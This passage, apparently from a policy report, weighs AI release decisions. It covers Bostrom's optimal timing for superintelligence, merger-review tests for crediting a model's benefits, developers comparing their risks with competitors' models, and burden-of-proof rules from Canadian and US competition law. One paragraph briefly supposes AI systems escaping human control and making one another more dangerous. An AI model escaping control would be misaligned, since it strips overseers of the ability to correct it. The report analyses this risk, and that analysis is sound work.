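The 15.8 percent figure depends on how well spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The main case also counts only people alive today. Doubling the risk from 1 percent to 2 percent raises the best amount to 23.2 percent of output. If the risk stays at 1 percent but society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best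 amount rises more, to 29.5 percent.

### The case for hurrying, from the interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people alive today should accept a great deal of risk to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically.

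In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left, and a superintelligence that didn't kill everyone would develop treatments that keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds. If their yearly risk of death stayed at that age's level, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching now raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any risk of extinction below about 97 percent.

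The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would give a break-even risk of 33 percent. If people valued each future year 3 percent less than the one before it, a rate Bostrom uses in later versions, the break-even risk with 1,400 years would be about 44 percent.

Developers can also delay a launch while researchers make the system safer, so they need not choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next version assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent of its current level each year, then under his formula it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, however high it was at first. Another year of work would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but 2.5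 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch.

Even people who consider only themselves would disagree about when to launch. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch when the risk is 48 percent, and someone with 60 years left should wait until it is 13 percent. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour speed, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He also considers discounting, risk aversion and safety tests, and in most of his cases a short wait is best. Because he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, he often favours building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't derive any particular policy from this, partly because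 a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The calculation oddly treats a 97 percent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Each person's odds of dying are the same in both cases, but only the first could leave nobody alive. Bostrom notes that his probability can stand for either. Jones also treats the two cases as equal, but observes that many people think they should count differently, which would mean lower cut-offs.

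### Counting people not yet born

The difference between extinction and delay matters most to anyone who counts future generations. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come after them, while a delay would harm only those who die waiting for AI's benefits. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity's survival more likely.

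Adapting his formula can show how much this matters. Suppose that only humanity's survival counts, and that other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1 percent chance (an invented figure) of ending humanity each year until a safe superintelligence removes them. Assume again that safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10 percent a year.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait, counting only people now alive | Best wait, counting only humanity's survival |
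|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

If two people count the same people but one puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 50, their preferred launch dates differ by about nine years. If they agree on the risk but count different people, the dates differ by 28 years, unless the risk is so low that one of them would launch at once. The gap would shrink if other dangers were greater. If those dangers posed a risk of 1 percent a year, someone who cares only about survival would wait 17 years when the risk from launching starts at 50 percent. Anthropic's aim of benefits that exceed costs for "the world at large" doesn't specify which people to count.

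Giving the future more weight can justify taking either less risk or more. Jones reran his model for AI that brings infinite consumption at once, with γ at 2 and much less discounting of later years. When AI didn't affect how long people lived, the cut-off for acceptable risk fell from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, because humanity had a more valuable future to lose. When AI halved the death rate, the cut-off rose from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50 percent risk to achieve that. People who find that conclusion repugnant can refuse to add up wellbeing in this way, but then they need another reason for giving future people so much weight.

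The case for counting only people now alive is that someone who is never conceived loses nothing and has no complaint. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that AI needs a special kind of analysis because it could end humanity. In replies to readers under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said that counting only people now alive is not his complete position and that he was working out what one part of a more complex ethics implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, which is true of most budgets. But caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to whether any exist, as his critics pointed out.

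The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most living people don't want what the calculation assumes they want. He thinks most would find it mad to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Jan Kulveit made a related point on LessWrong, that Bostrom's patient has no say in whether or when to have the operation. Many people want their children to outlive them and the world to continue, so a calculation that omits these wishes is incomplete even as an account of people now alive. Bostrom argues that love for children and grandchildren is roughly cancelled by love for ageing parents, which pulls the other way. This argument doesn't extend to the wish for humanity to survive, because nothing similar offsets it.

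Other readers questioned the options he compares. One pointed out that AI could bring about something worse than death, such as a few powerful people using it to rule everyone else permanently. Counting such outcomes would lower the break-even risk, because some launches that don't kill people would still leave them worse off. Another asked why the main calculation gave so little weight to medical research that could lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom told a different reader, who had suggested freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait for superintelligence but had been slow so far.

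### Waiting to learn, and what waiting costs

Delay can also be worthwhile because it shows whether a technology is dangerous before people depend on it. In a hypothetical example, a technology is worth $10 billion a year for 20 years if it is safe. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, and after a year everyone will know whether it is. If it is harmful and already in use, there is a 50 percent chance that nobody can withdraw it, which costs $150 billion. Adopting it now is worth $147 billion on average: $10 billion in the first year, plus 80 percent of the remaining $190 billion, minus an expected loss of $15 billion. Waiting a year is worth $152 billion on average. Adopting now would pass a cost-benefit test, but waiting is better because the $10 billion gained in the first year is less than the $15 billion expected loss that waiting avoids.

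Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and the damage grows with the technology's power. If the disaster comes, half of the industries using the new technology can't switch back to the old one. They set the initial chance that a disaster is coming at 20 percent and, if one is coming, the average wait at 20 years.

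Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. After 20 such years, the 20 percent chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to extend it to others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

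Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when the future is going to be very rich, a short delay matters little by comparison. The second reason fails for a patient who will die during the delay, and Acemoglu and Lensman measure the benefits only as output. They also find that firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and that governments could improve matters by taxing its use or by keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until it has a good record.

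The case for waiting depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) summarises Gans (2024), a study of adoption when harms are uncertain, as showing that learning from use generally favours faster adoption. Both can be true of AI. Developers find many faults only after release, but no one should rely on experience to learn whether a model can help someone start a pandemic.

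Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that a pause in which nobody learns anything only prolongs exposure to existing models. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the total risk if it starts within about 13 months and raises it if it starts later, when the existing model is already dangerous. This result is in tension with Bostrom's preference for pausing late. The disagreement is about whether safety researchers would learn enough from a finished system to outweigh the danger of having it.

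Some safety measures may cause smaller losses than a general delay. In another of Gan's scenarios, a developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service during an 18-month surge in AI progress. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, and new models arrive on the same dates. Customers bear a modest loss, and everyone else gets much of the protection. These results follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts.

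The total loss from delaying AI depends on what it would have done in the meantime. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, but AI could have prevented only some of the deaths during a year's delay, since new treatments need trials and factories. The loss of income is easier to estimate. If AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent, a year's delay would cost an average American about $4,500 of consumption in the first year. For as long as the fast growth lasted, later consumption would be about 7 percent lower than without the delay.

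How much such a delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile depends on the model. Suppose launching an AI system today carries a 3 percent risk of extinction. In Jones's model with γ at 2, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 2.9 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the risk has to fall to 2.4 percent. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people now alive and assumes AI would let them live 1,400 years, it has to fall to 0.6 percent. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival and puts other extinction risks at 0.1 percent a year, a fall to 2.9 percent is enough.

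## Which benefits may be credited to an AI model

Jones and Bostrom could assume how much good advanced AI would do because they were studying AI as a whole. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to work out how much of that good depends on the release. Competition authorities often face a similar problem when merging companies claim savings they could have made without merging.

### Four tests from merger review

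The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rely on merger guidelines they issued in 2023. The heads of both agencies decided in February 2025 to keep them, according to Reed Smith's *New FTC and DOJ leadership somewhat surprisingly sticks with 2023 merger guidelines*. In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI mergers (Brown 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

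Under these guidelines, the agencies credit a benefit only if the companies could not achieve it without the merger, for example by growing on their own or signing a contract. The companies must support the claim with evidence that doesn't rest on their own predictions. The benefit must also prevent the loss of competition in the affected market within a short time, so savings that only enrich the merged firm don't count. Gains from using new market power to force worse terms on suppliers don't count either.

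The European Commission has long used a similar test, under which a benefit must be verifiable, specific to the merger and good for consumers. ERT (2026), a lobby group for large European companies, notes that this three-part test comes from the Commission's guidelines and is not in the EU's merger law as such. The Commission has now replaced those guidelines. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the new ones apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027 and give more detailed guidance on benefits, including innovations that take longer to arrive.

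The Commission's April 2026 draft kept all three conditions, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines*. Companies had to compare the merger with less harmful alternatives that were "realistic and attainable". They could not dismiss an alternative just because the merger would earn them more.

The gas merger described at the start of the report saved $1 a cylinder by closing a duplicate depot. That saving fails the first test if one of the firms was about to close its depot anyway. It fails the second if the two could have shared a depot under a contract and kept competing for customers. It fails the third if nobody has accounts showing what the depot cost. It fails the fourth on the figures given, because the workshops' price rose from $10 to $12. Each test has an equivalent for AI.

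| Test | Question about a merger | Question about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Would the saving happen without the merger? | Would the benefit arrive without this release? |
| Less harmful route | Could a contract or a smaller deal achieve it? | Would restricted access or a narrower model deliver it? |
| Verification | Can an outsider check the figure? | Has anyone measured the result, and not just the use? |
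| Reach | Do the customers who lose competition gain? | Do the people exposed to the danger gain? |

### A trial, a restricted release and a coding study

Some of the best evidence that AI helps people comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which radiologists used an AI system. They reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths, and some cancers found by screening would never have become dangerous.

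This benefit does well on most of the tests. Women were randomly assigned to get the AI or not, so the researchers can be confident that it caused the difference. They measured cancers found, which is much closer to what patients care about than the number of hospitals using the system. The women who bore the risk of a missed cancer also stood to gain.

The system in the trial reads mammograms and can't help anyone make a weapon, so a frontier developer can't credit the result to a general-purpose model. The trial also makes some of the developer's other claims harder to support. If the developer says its new model will improve cancer screening, it has to show that the model does better than a specialised system that carries almost none of the same danger.

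Frontier developers could run similar trials. A company that can't serve every laboratory at once could choose by lottery which ones get a new model first, then compare their discoveries with those of laboratories using older models. That would directly measure the new model's added benefit. It would miss slow benefits, such as a drug that takes ten years to develop, but it would be much better evidence than the number of scientists who logged in.

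Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, described earlier, is an example of a less harmful route. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability as a reason for the restriction, but selected defenders could still use that ability to find and fix software flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Attackers most need the ability to exploit flaws, although defenders also use working attacks to decide which flaws to fix first.

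When a restricted release is possible, the developer should credit a general release only with the benefits it adds beyond the restricted one. Suppose a general release would bring benefits worth $100 million and expected losses of $40 million. It would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. But if restricted access would bring $80 million of benefits and $5 million of expected losses, moving to general access would add only $20 million of benefits and $35 million of expected losses, so the move would fail the test.

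Restricted access lets the developer choose who gets protection, and a small hospital or town council may be left out even though criminals regularly attack such places. Defenders also lose their advantage once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, which on Epoch AI's estimate might take about seven months. These are good reasons to widen access in stages, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5 with filters in June. But they don't justify counting defenders' gains as a benefit of general release when those defenders already had the model.

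Software development shows why the measure of benefit matters. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. A developer that counted code written could therefore report a gain six times as large as one that counted finished products, and even the smaller figure may overstate what users received. Code is useful only after it has been reviewed, tested and built into something people want. The study also measured the effect of AI coding tools in general, so a developer can credit a new model only with the part of the 30 percent that older models could not have provided.

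### Reaching the people at risk

The last test is the hardest for most AI releases to meet. Faster programming mainly benefits software companies and their customers, while a pathogen also endangers people who have no computer. The Commission's draft would have credited benefits outside the affected market only if they fully compensated substantially all consumers who were harmed. Under that standard, almost no gain in programming speed could justify a biological risk.

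Benefits of the same kind as the danger are more likely to reach the people at risk. If a model finds flaws in hospital software, the patients whom a cyberattack would have hurt gain from the repairs, even if they have never heard of the model. A model that helps health agencies detect outbreaks sooner protects some of the people whom an engineered virus would threaten. These benefits must still pass the other tests before they are credited to the model.

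Wolters Kluwer's analysis objects that this requirement goes further than EU law demands, and that people may value benefits that go to others. The second point is reasonable for AI too, since someone with a one in a million chance of harm might gladly accept it so that other people's children could get a cure. But a developer that relies on this generosity should have some evidence that the people exposed to the risk feel it, and the surveys described earlier suggest that many would rather go slower.

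### Using one baseline for benefits and risks

A developer can appear to pass all four tests and still get the wrong answer if it measures benefits and risks against different baselines. For example, it might count only the risk its model adds beyond that of competitors' models, but count every benefit to its users, including those they would have got from a competitor.

The earlier example of a model that helps attackers shows how large the error can be. Serious attacks cause 200 expected deaths a year without modern AI, 216 with rival models, and 220 once the new model joins them. Suppose that medical uses of AI also save 47 lives a year with rival models alone, and 50 once the new model is added.

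| Expected lives per year | No modern AI | Rival models only | Rival models and the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by medical uses | 0 | 47 | 50 |
| Lost to additional attacks | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Net | 0 | +31 | +30 |

Suppose a developer compares both the benefits and the risks of its model with those of rival models, and finds that releasing it would save three lives and cause four deaths. It should not release the model. If it instead compared the benefits with a world without AI, but still compared the risks with rival models, it would claim 50 lives saved and four lost, a net gain of 46. No choice open to anyone produces that gain, and the best available outcome, a net gain of 31, requires not releasing the model.

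Measuring both benefits and harms against a world without AI is consistent, but it only shows whether AI as a whole has done more good than harm. In this example it has, with a gain of 30. That doesn't justify adding this model to the others, because the rival models alone would bring a gain of 31. If the rival models would have saved only 40 people, the new model would save ten more lives and lead to four more deaths, so releasing it would be right. The break-even point is 46 people saved by the rival models. The developer therefore needs to know what its users would do without its model, which is difficult to find out but easier to estimate than the chance of a pandemic.

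Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework shows how a developer could mix the two baselines. It allowed the company to relax its recommended security for a model if public models with weaker security had similar abilities, or if the company judged that the benefits of letting people download the model outweighed the risks. The first condition measured risk against other companies' models, but the second set no baseline for benefits. Anthropic's February report was more careful because it counted only benefits beyond those of the industry as a whole.

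### The argument over competitors' models

Developers have a serious argument for comparing their risks with their competitors'. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts this approach with a fixed standard, such as the level of risk in 2023. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold back careful companies while careless ones continue, and it ignores changes in the world that are unrelated to AI. Safeguards also get in the way of honest users. If a terrorist can already use an equally capable model with no filters, a second company that blocks biology questions may frustrate thousands of researchers without stopping anyone.

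Williams and colleagues, writing for GovAI in October 2025, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline. Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained why. Anthropic argued in its policy at the time that if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from relaxing its own would be "small". It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI said it would adjust its safeguards only if it could rigorously confirm that this had happened, the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it announced the change. It also said it would remain more protective than the other developer.

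Such a claim is hard to check. The company has to establish how dangerous the rival's model is and how well the rival's safeguards work, and then show that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections. It knows much less about other companies' models, and rivals may hide their safeguards for commercial or security reasons. A company under competitive pressure also has a motive to underestimate its rival's safeguards.

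Even with perfect information, a second model can raise the total risk. An attacker may not know that the more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to use, particularly if it has to be run on the attacker's own computers. For systems that might escape human control, a second model adds another chance of disaster. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

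They describe two ways standards could erode. In a race to the bottom, one careless company relaxes its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing customers. The slower way is the build-up of small marginal risks described earlier, which they compare to water heating too gradually for a frog to notice. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include most of these companies, calls the same danger "risk creep".

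OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this erosion but not prevent it. If its safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 80 percent, OpenAI could cut its own to 81 percent and still be more protective, but 19 in 100 dangerous requests would get through instead of 1 in 100. Its condition about overall risk is the real protection, but outsiders would find that condition the hardest to check.

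Companies in other industries can rarely justify their safety practices by comparing themselves with the worst performer. GovAI's researchers remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but on the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which makes the comparison a minimum standard. AI developers could likewise compare their safeguards with the strongest in the industry.

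A miner works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Courts in some countries hold all five mine operators responsible, even though each can truthfully say that the miner would have died even without the exposure at its mine. Likewise, if every AI developer could excuse its contribution by pointing to the others, nobody would be responsible for a danger they had created together.

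### Whether strict tests undervalue innovation

Critics of merger policy say that strict tests favour small, certain savings over large, uncertain ones. A company can document the cost of a depot much more easily than the value of a drug it hasn't discovered. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*, the Commission has never formally approved a merger because its benefits outweighed a harm to competition that the Commission had identified.

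The April draft set different standards of proof for the Commission and the merging companies, which bears directly on AI. The Commission could object that a merger weakened rivalry in research without predicting which product would be lost. The companies had to show that their innovation was likely to succeed and, in principle, that its benefits would begin soon after the merger. Wolters Kluwer's analysis argues that companies will often be unable to meet this standard, and that research has value even when a project fails, because people learn from it.

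This objection is strong in the case of AI. Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with an AI model, so the risk in a risk-benefit determination is a forecast, and a critic who counts unlikely disasters should also count unlikely cures. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of bringing forward by two years a drug that would save 2,000 lives a year. Under a test that counts only likely benefits, the model gets no credit, because it probably won't speed up the drug. But its expected benefit is 200 lives (5 percent of 4,000), which may be more than the expected deaths from its misuse.

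The tests for cause and for a less harmful route still apply to this larger figure. If a rival would offer an equally capable model six months later, the release brings the drug forward by only six months, and the expected gain falls to 50 lives. If the developer could give the model to drug researchers alone, a general release adds nothing to that gain. Developers can therefore count uncertain benefits while following strict rules about which of them to credit to the release.

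The other reply is that uncertain benefits are easy to invent. Evidence also suggests that promises of innovation often disappoint. Barbini and Renié (2026) argue in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, a post on a European consumer organisation's blog, that mergers have on average led to less innovation and higher markups. An AI release may well bring more innovation than a merger, but its developer has the same incentive as merging companies to choose an optimistic number. Changing the 5 percent to 10 would double the claimed benefit, and no outsider could prove the new figure wrong at the time.

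Forecasts become more credible when people can check them later. Before a release, a developer could publish how much it expects the model to shorten a particular kind of research, and how many months' lead that would give its users over users of rival models. A year later, anyone could compare the forecast with what happened. If a company's past forecasts were twice as high as the results, a reviewer could reasonably halve its next one.

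## Who must prove the benefits, and what happens to harm that cannot be measured

A developer has to decide on a release before anyone can check its forecasts. Reviewers therefore need rules for cases the evidence cannot settle, and lawyers distinguish four kinds of rule.

A duty to bring evidence requires a party to offer something concrete before anyone will consider its claim. A duty to persuade is the burden of proof described earlier, and a party that bears it loses if it does not convince the decision-maker. The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be, which is "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. A presumption is a conclusion the decision-maker draws from a simpler fact until somebody rebuts it.

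Suppose a regulator presumes that a model is dangerous if it scores above a certain level on a biology test. The developer must then bring evidence that it isn't, such as a trial in which novices using the model did no better than novices using a search engine. If the law cancels the presumption once the developer brings such evidence, the regulator must still persuade a court that the model is dangerous, so a trial with a doubtful result is enough to let the developer go ahead. If the developer must instead persuade the court that the model is not dangerous, the same trial keeps the model off the market.

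### How the cost of a mistake moves the burden

A reviewer can mistakenly release a dangerous model or withhold a safe one. If both mistakes would do equal harm, the reviewer should go with whichever is more likely, danger or safety. If one would do far more harm, the reviewer should release the model only when the chance that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm of a disaster, is less than the chance that it is safe, multiplied by the harm of withholding it. The table applies this rule to invented figures for harm.

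| Cost of releasing a dangerous model | Cost of withholding a safe model | Release if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| $9 billion | $1 billion | 10% |
| $99 billion | $1 billion | 1% |
| $999 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% |

Suppose experience suggests that 5 percent of models like this one are dangerous. If a disaster would cost $9 billion, the reviewer should allow the release unless a critic brings evidence against it. If it would cost $99 billion, the reviewer should keep the model off the market until the developer brings evidence that lowers the chance of danger to below 1 percent. The larger potential loss moves the burden of proof from the critic to the developer, even though the model is the same.

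If a model passes a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6 percent. That is low enough to sell the model if a disaster would cost $99 billion, but not if it would cost $999 billion. If the model fails, the chance rises to 32 percent, which is too high in every row but the top one. The test is worth running, but a developer has little reason to run it if the model will go on sale anyway. The burden of proof therefore also affects how much evidence anyone collects.

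The calculation can also favour release. If a drug might save people who would otherwise die within months, wrongly withholding it may do more harm than wrongly approving it. But developers can test most AI models again next month, so wrongly withholding a safe model usually only delays its benefits, while some of the harm from releasing a dangerous one is permanent.

### *Tervita*: giving unmeasured harm no weight

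Oil and gas companies in north-eastern British Columbia pay to bury contaminated soil in lined landfills. A company called Tervita owned the only two in the region, and in 2011 it bought a firm with a permit for a third, the Babkirk site. The Competition Tribunal found that Babkirk would otherwise have become a rival landfill and that competition would have cut prices by about 10 percent, so it ordered Tervita to sell the site.

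Tervita relied on the efficiencies defence in section 96, but the Tribunal rejected savings that Tervita could achieve sooner than another buyer only because legal proceedings would delay that buyer. This left small savings in overhead, which the Federal Court of Appeal said in 2013 were less than the yearly pay of a half-time junior employee.

However, the Commissioner had made a serious mistake. She had an estimate of the price difference but hadn't properly estimated how customers would respond to it, so there was no reliable figure for the deadweight loss.

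An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose yearly sales are $10 million, the merger keeps prices 10 percent higher than they would have been, and the savings are $15,000. By the approximation used in *Superior Propane*, the deadweight loss is $50,000 times the elasticity of demand, so the savings exceed the loss only if the elasticity is below 0.3. If prices would have been well above cost even without the merger, with a margin of 40 percent, the loss is about $450,000 times the elasticity, and the savings exceed it only if the elasticity is below about 0.03. A rough estimate of the elasticity would then be enough to doubt that the merger was worthwhile.

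The Federal Court of Appeal reasoned in much this way. It criticised the Tribunal for using a defective estimate of the loss and for relying on judgement for effects that the Commissioner could have measured. But it held that the Tribunal couldn't treat the harm as zero just because nobody had quantified it. The weight of the harm was undetermined, and Tervita had the burden of showing that its savings offset it. Tervita lost again because negligible savings couldn't offset a known harm.

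The Supreme Court of Canada reversed this in January 2015. Justice Rothstein, who had written the final *Superior Propane* ruling as an appeal judge, wrote for the majority. The Commissioner had to prove that the merger would substantially lessen or prevent competition, and had to put a figure on every harm that could be measured. The company had to prove everything else, including that its savings were greater than the harm and offset it. Harm that the Commissioner could have measured but didn't would count as zero. The Commissioner could still ask the Tribunal to consider harm that could not be measured, if there was evidence for it.

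Because the harm was counted as zero and the majority required no minimum saving, saving part of one junior salary was enough for Tervita to keep the Babkirk site. The majority accepted that Parliament probably did not have this kind of case in mind when it created the defence. Justice Karakatsanis dissented and would have let the known but unmeasured harm outweigh such trivial savings.

The majority was concerned about fairness. A company can't respond to a harm of unknown size, and it can't predict whether a merger is lawful if a tribunal may give that harm any weight it likes. The rule also encourages the Commissioner to measure the harm, which an agency with legal powers to demand documents can usually do. But when the Commissioner fails to measure it, the rule harms the wrong people. The oil and gas producers who would pay more for waste disposal didn't choose the Commissioner's evidence,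 yet they lost the benefit of competition because that evidence didn't include an estimate of the harm.

### What *Secure Energy* changed

In 2021 another waste company, Secure, bought Tervita itself. In *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Secure Energy Services Inc* (2023), the Competition Tribunal found that the merger had substantially lessened competition in 136 local markets and remarked that it was "difficult to conceive of a more anti-competitive merger". This time the Commissioner presented three economic models. Secure argued that he still couldn't measure the deadweight loss beyond "illustrative calculations".

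Much of the dispute was about harm other than higher prices. Secure was closing or partly closing about two dozen sites, so customers would have to drive their waste further and perhaps queue for longer. Secure said the law didn't recognise harm of this kind as deadweight loss. The Tribunal held that it did, but only to the extent that the Commissioner could prove the harm.

| Harm | Estimate, $ million a year | Amount counted | Reason |
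|---|---|---|---|
| Everything customers lost when nearby sites closed, including longer journeys and waits | 36.2 | Only the journeys | Two of the three members found the model out of line with the other evidence |
| Longer journeys | 7.2 | 2.8 | Some sites would not fully close, and some customers were outside the areas where the firms had competed |
| Longer waits | 13.8 | 0 | The Commissioner's expert had assumed 30 extra minutes on each of 178,000 trips |
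| Higher prices | 6 | 0.5 to at least 1.5 | The expert had used price estimates that he later lowered |

The standard can be harsh. Some customers probably did wait longer, but the Tribunal gave the extra waiting time no weight because there was no evidence of its length.

Together the proven harms came to between $3.3 million and at least $4.3 million a year. Secure had proved savings of $4.6 million, more than both figures. But the merger had already been hurting customers for about two years, so the Tribunal counted twelve years of harm against ten years of future savings, which raised the harm to between $4.3 million and at least $5.6 million. It ruled that Secure's savings had to exceed the whole range, not just the low end. It added that in a close case it would favour the Commissioner because his estimates had been cautious.

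Secure appealed, arguing that it was unfair to weigh only some of its savings against all of the harm. In *Secure Energy Services Inc. v. Commissioner of Competition* (2023), the Federal Court of Appeal ruled that the Act required this. The Act counted only the savings that the Tribunal's order would destroy, but it counted the effects of "any" loss of competition. On Secure's reading, the loss of a single dollar of savings could have prevented an order, which Secure didn't deny. In *SECURE Energy Services Inc. v. Commissioner of Competition* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal. A note by the Tribunal, *Commissioner of Competition v Secure Energy Services Inc* (2023), lists the 29 sites that Secure had to sell. They include Silverberry, one of the two landfills that the 2015 ruling had protected from competition.

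These decisions made the defence harder to use but left the central rule of *Tervita* in place. The Tribunal calculated from the experts' figures that the deadweight loss from higher prices was about $10.5 million a year, at least seven times the highest figure it had proof for. It was inclined to accept this estimate but believed that *Tervita* prevented it, because the Commissioner had never claimed more than $6 million and Secure had had no chance to respond. If Secure had proved savings of $8 million, the merger would probably have survived even though the Tribunal's own estimate of the total harm was above $13 million. The Tribunal could have solved this simply by sending its calculation to both sides and inviting replies.

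*Tervita* did encourage better evidence, and the Tribunal welcomed the Commissioner's efforts to measure harm that courts previously had to guess at. But measuring it was expensive. The Commissioner claimed $2.6 million for expenses, mostly for experts, after a 19-day hearing with more than 40,000 pages of written evidence.

### The American three steps

American courts generally review mergers in three steps, which a federal appeals court set out in *Baker Hughes* (1990). The government must first show that the merger would make the market much more concentrated, and the court then presumes that it would harm competition. The merging firms must then bring evidence that the presumption is misleading in their case. If they do, the government must bring further evidence, and it keeps the duty to persuade throughout. Canada has since also adopted presumptions based on market share.

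The stronger the government's case against a merger, the stronger the firms' proof of its benefits must be. In *Heinz* (2001), two of the three main American makers of baby food wanted to merge and said they would save money by moving production into one modern factory. A trial judge allowed the merger, but the appeals court blocked it because such a concentrated market required proof of "extraordinary efficiencies". In 2017 the same court rejected the health insurer Anthem's purchase of its rival Cigna, despite a claim that it would save $2.4 billion a year in medical costs. The majority doubted that the savings depended on the merger or would be achieved.

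Claims of savings have rarely succeeded. No American appeals court is known to have allowed an otherwise unlawful merger because of its efficiencies alone, though efficiencies have helped in combination with other evidence. In 2020, a judge allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint partly because he believed the merged network would be better and cheaper to run. Sprint was also struggling, and the companies had agreed to help set up a new rival.

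The low success rate might mean that most claims were weak, or that courts demanded too much proof. We can't tell which from the court record, since the agencies might not challenge mergers with convincing savings. But the American method does avoid the outcome in *Tervita*, because a government that has proved high concentration doesn't lose for failing to put a dollar figure on the harm.

### Drugs and pesticides, where the seller must prove the case

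Before 1962, an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and its application took effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected in time. An FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more data. In other countries, the drug caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Congress then required companies to show from well-controlled studies that a drug works and to get the FDA's approval before selling it, so a drug without that evidence stays off the market.

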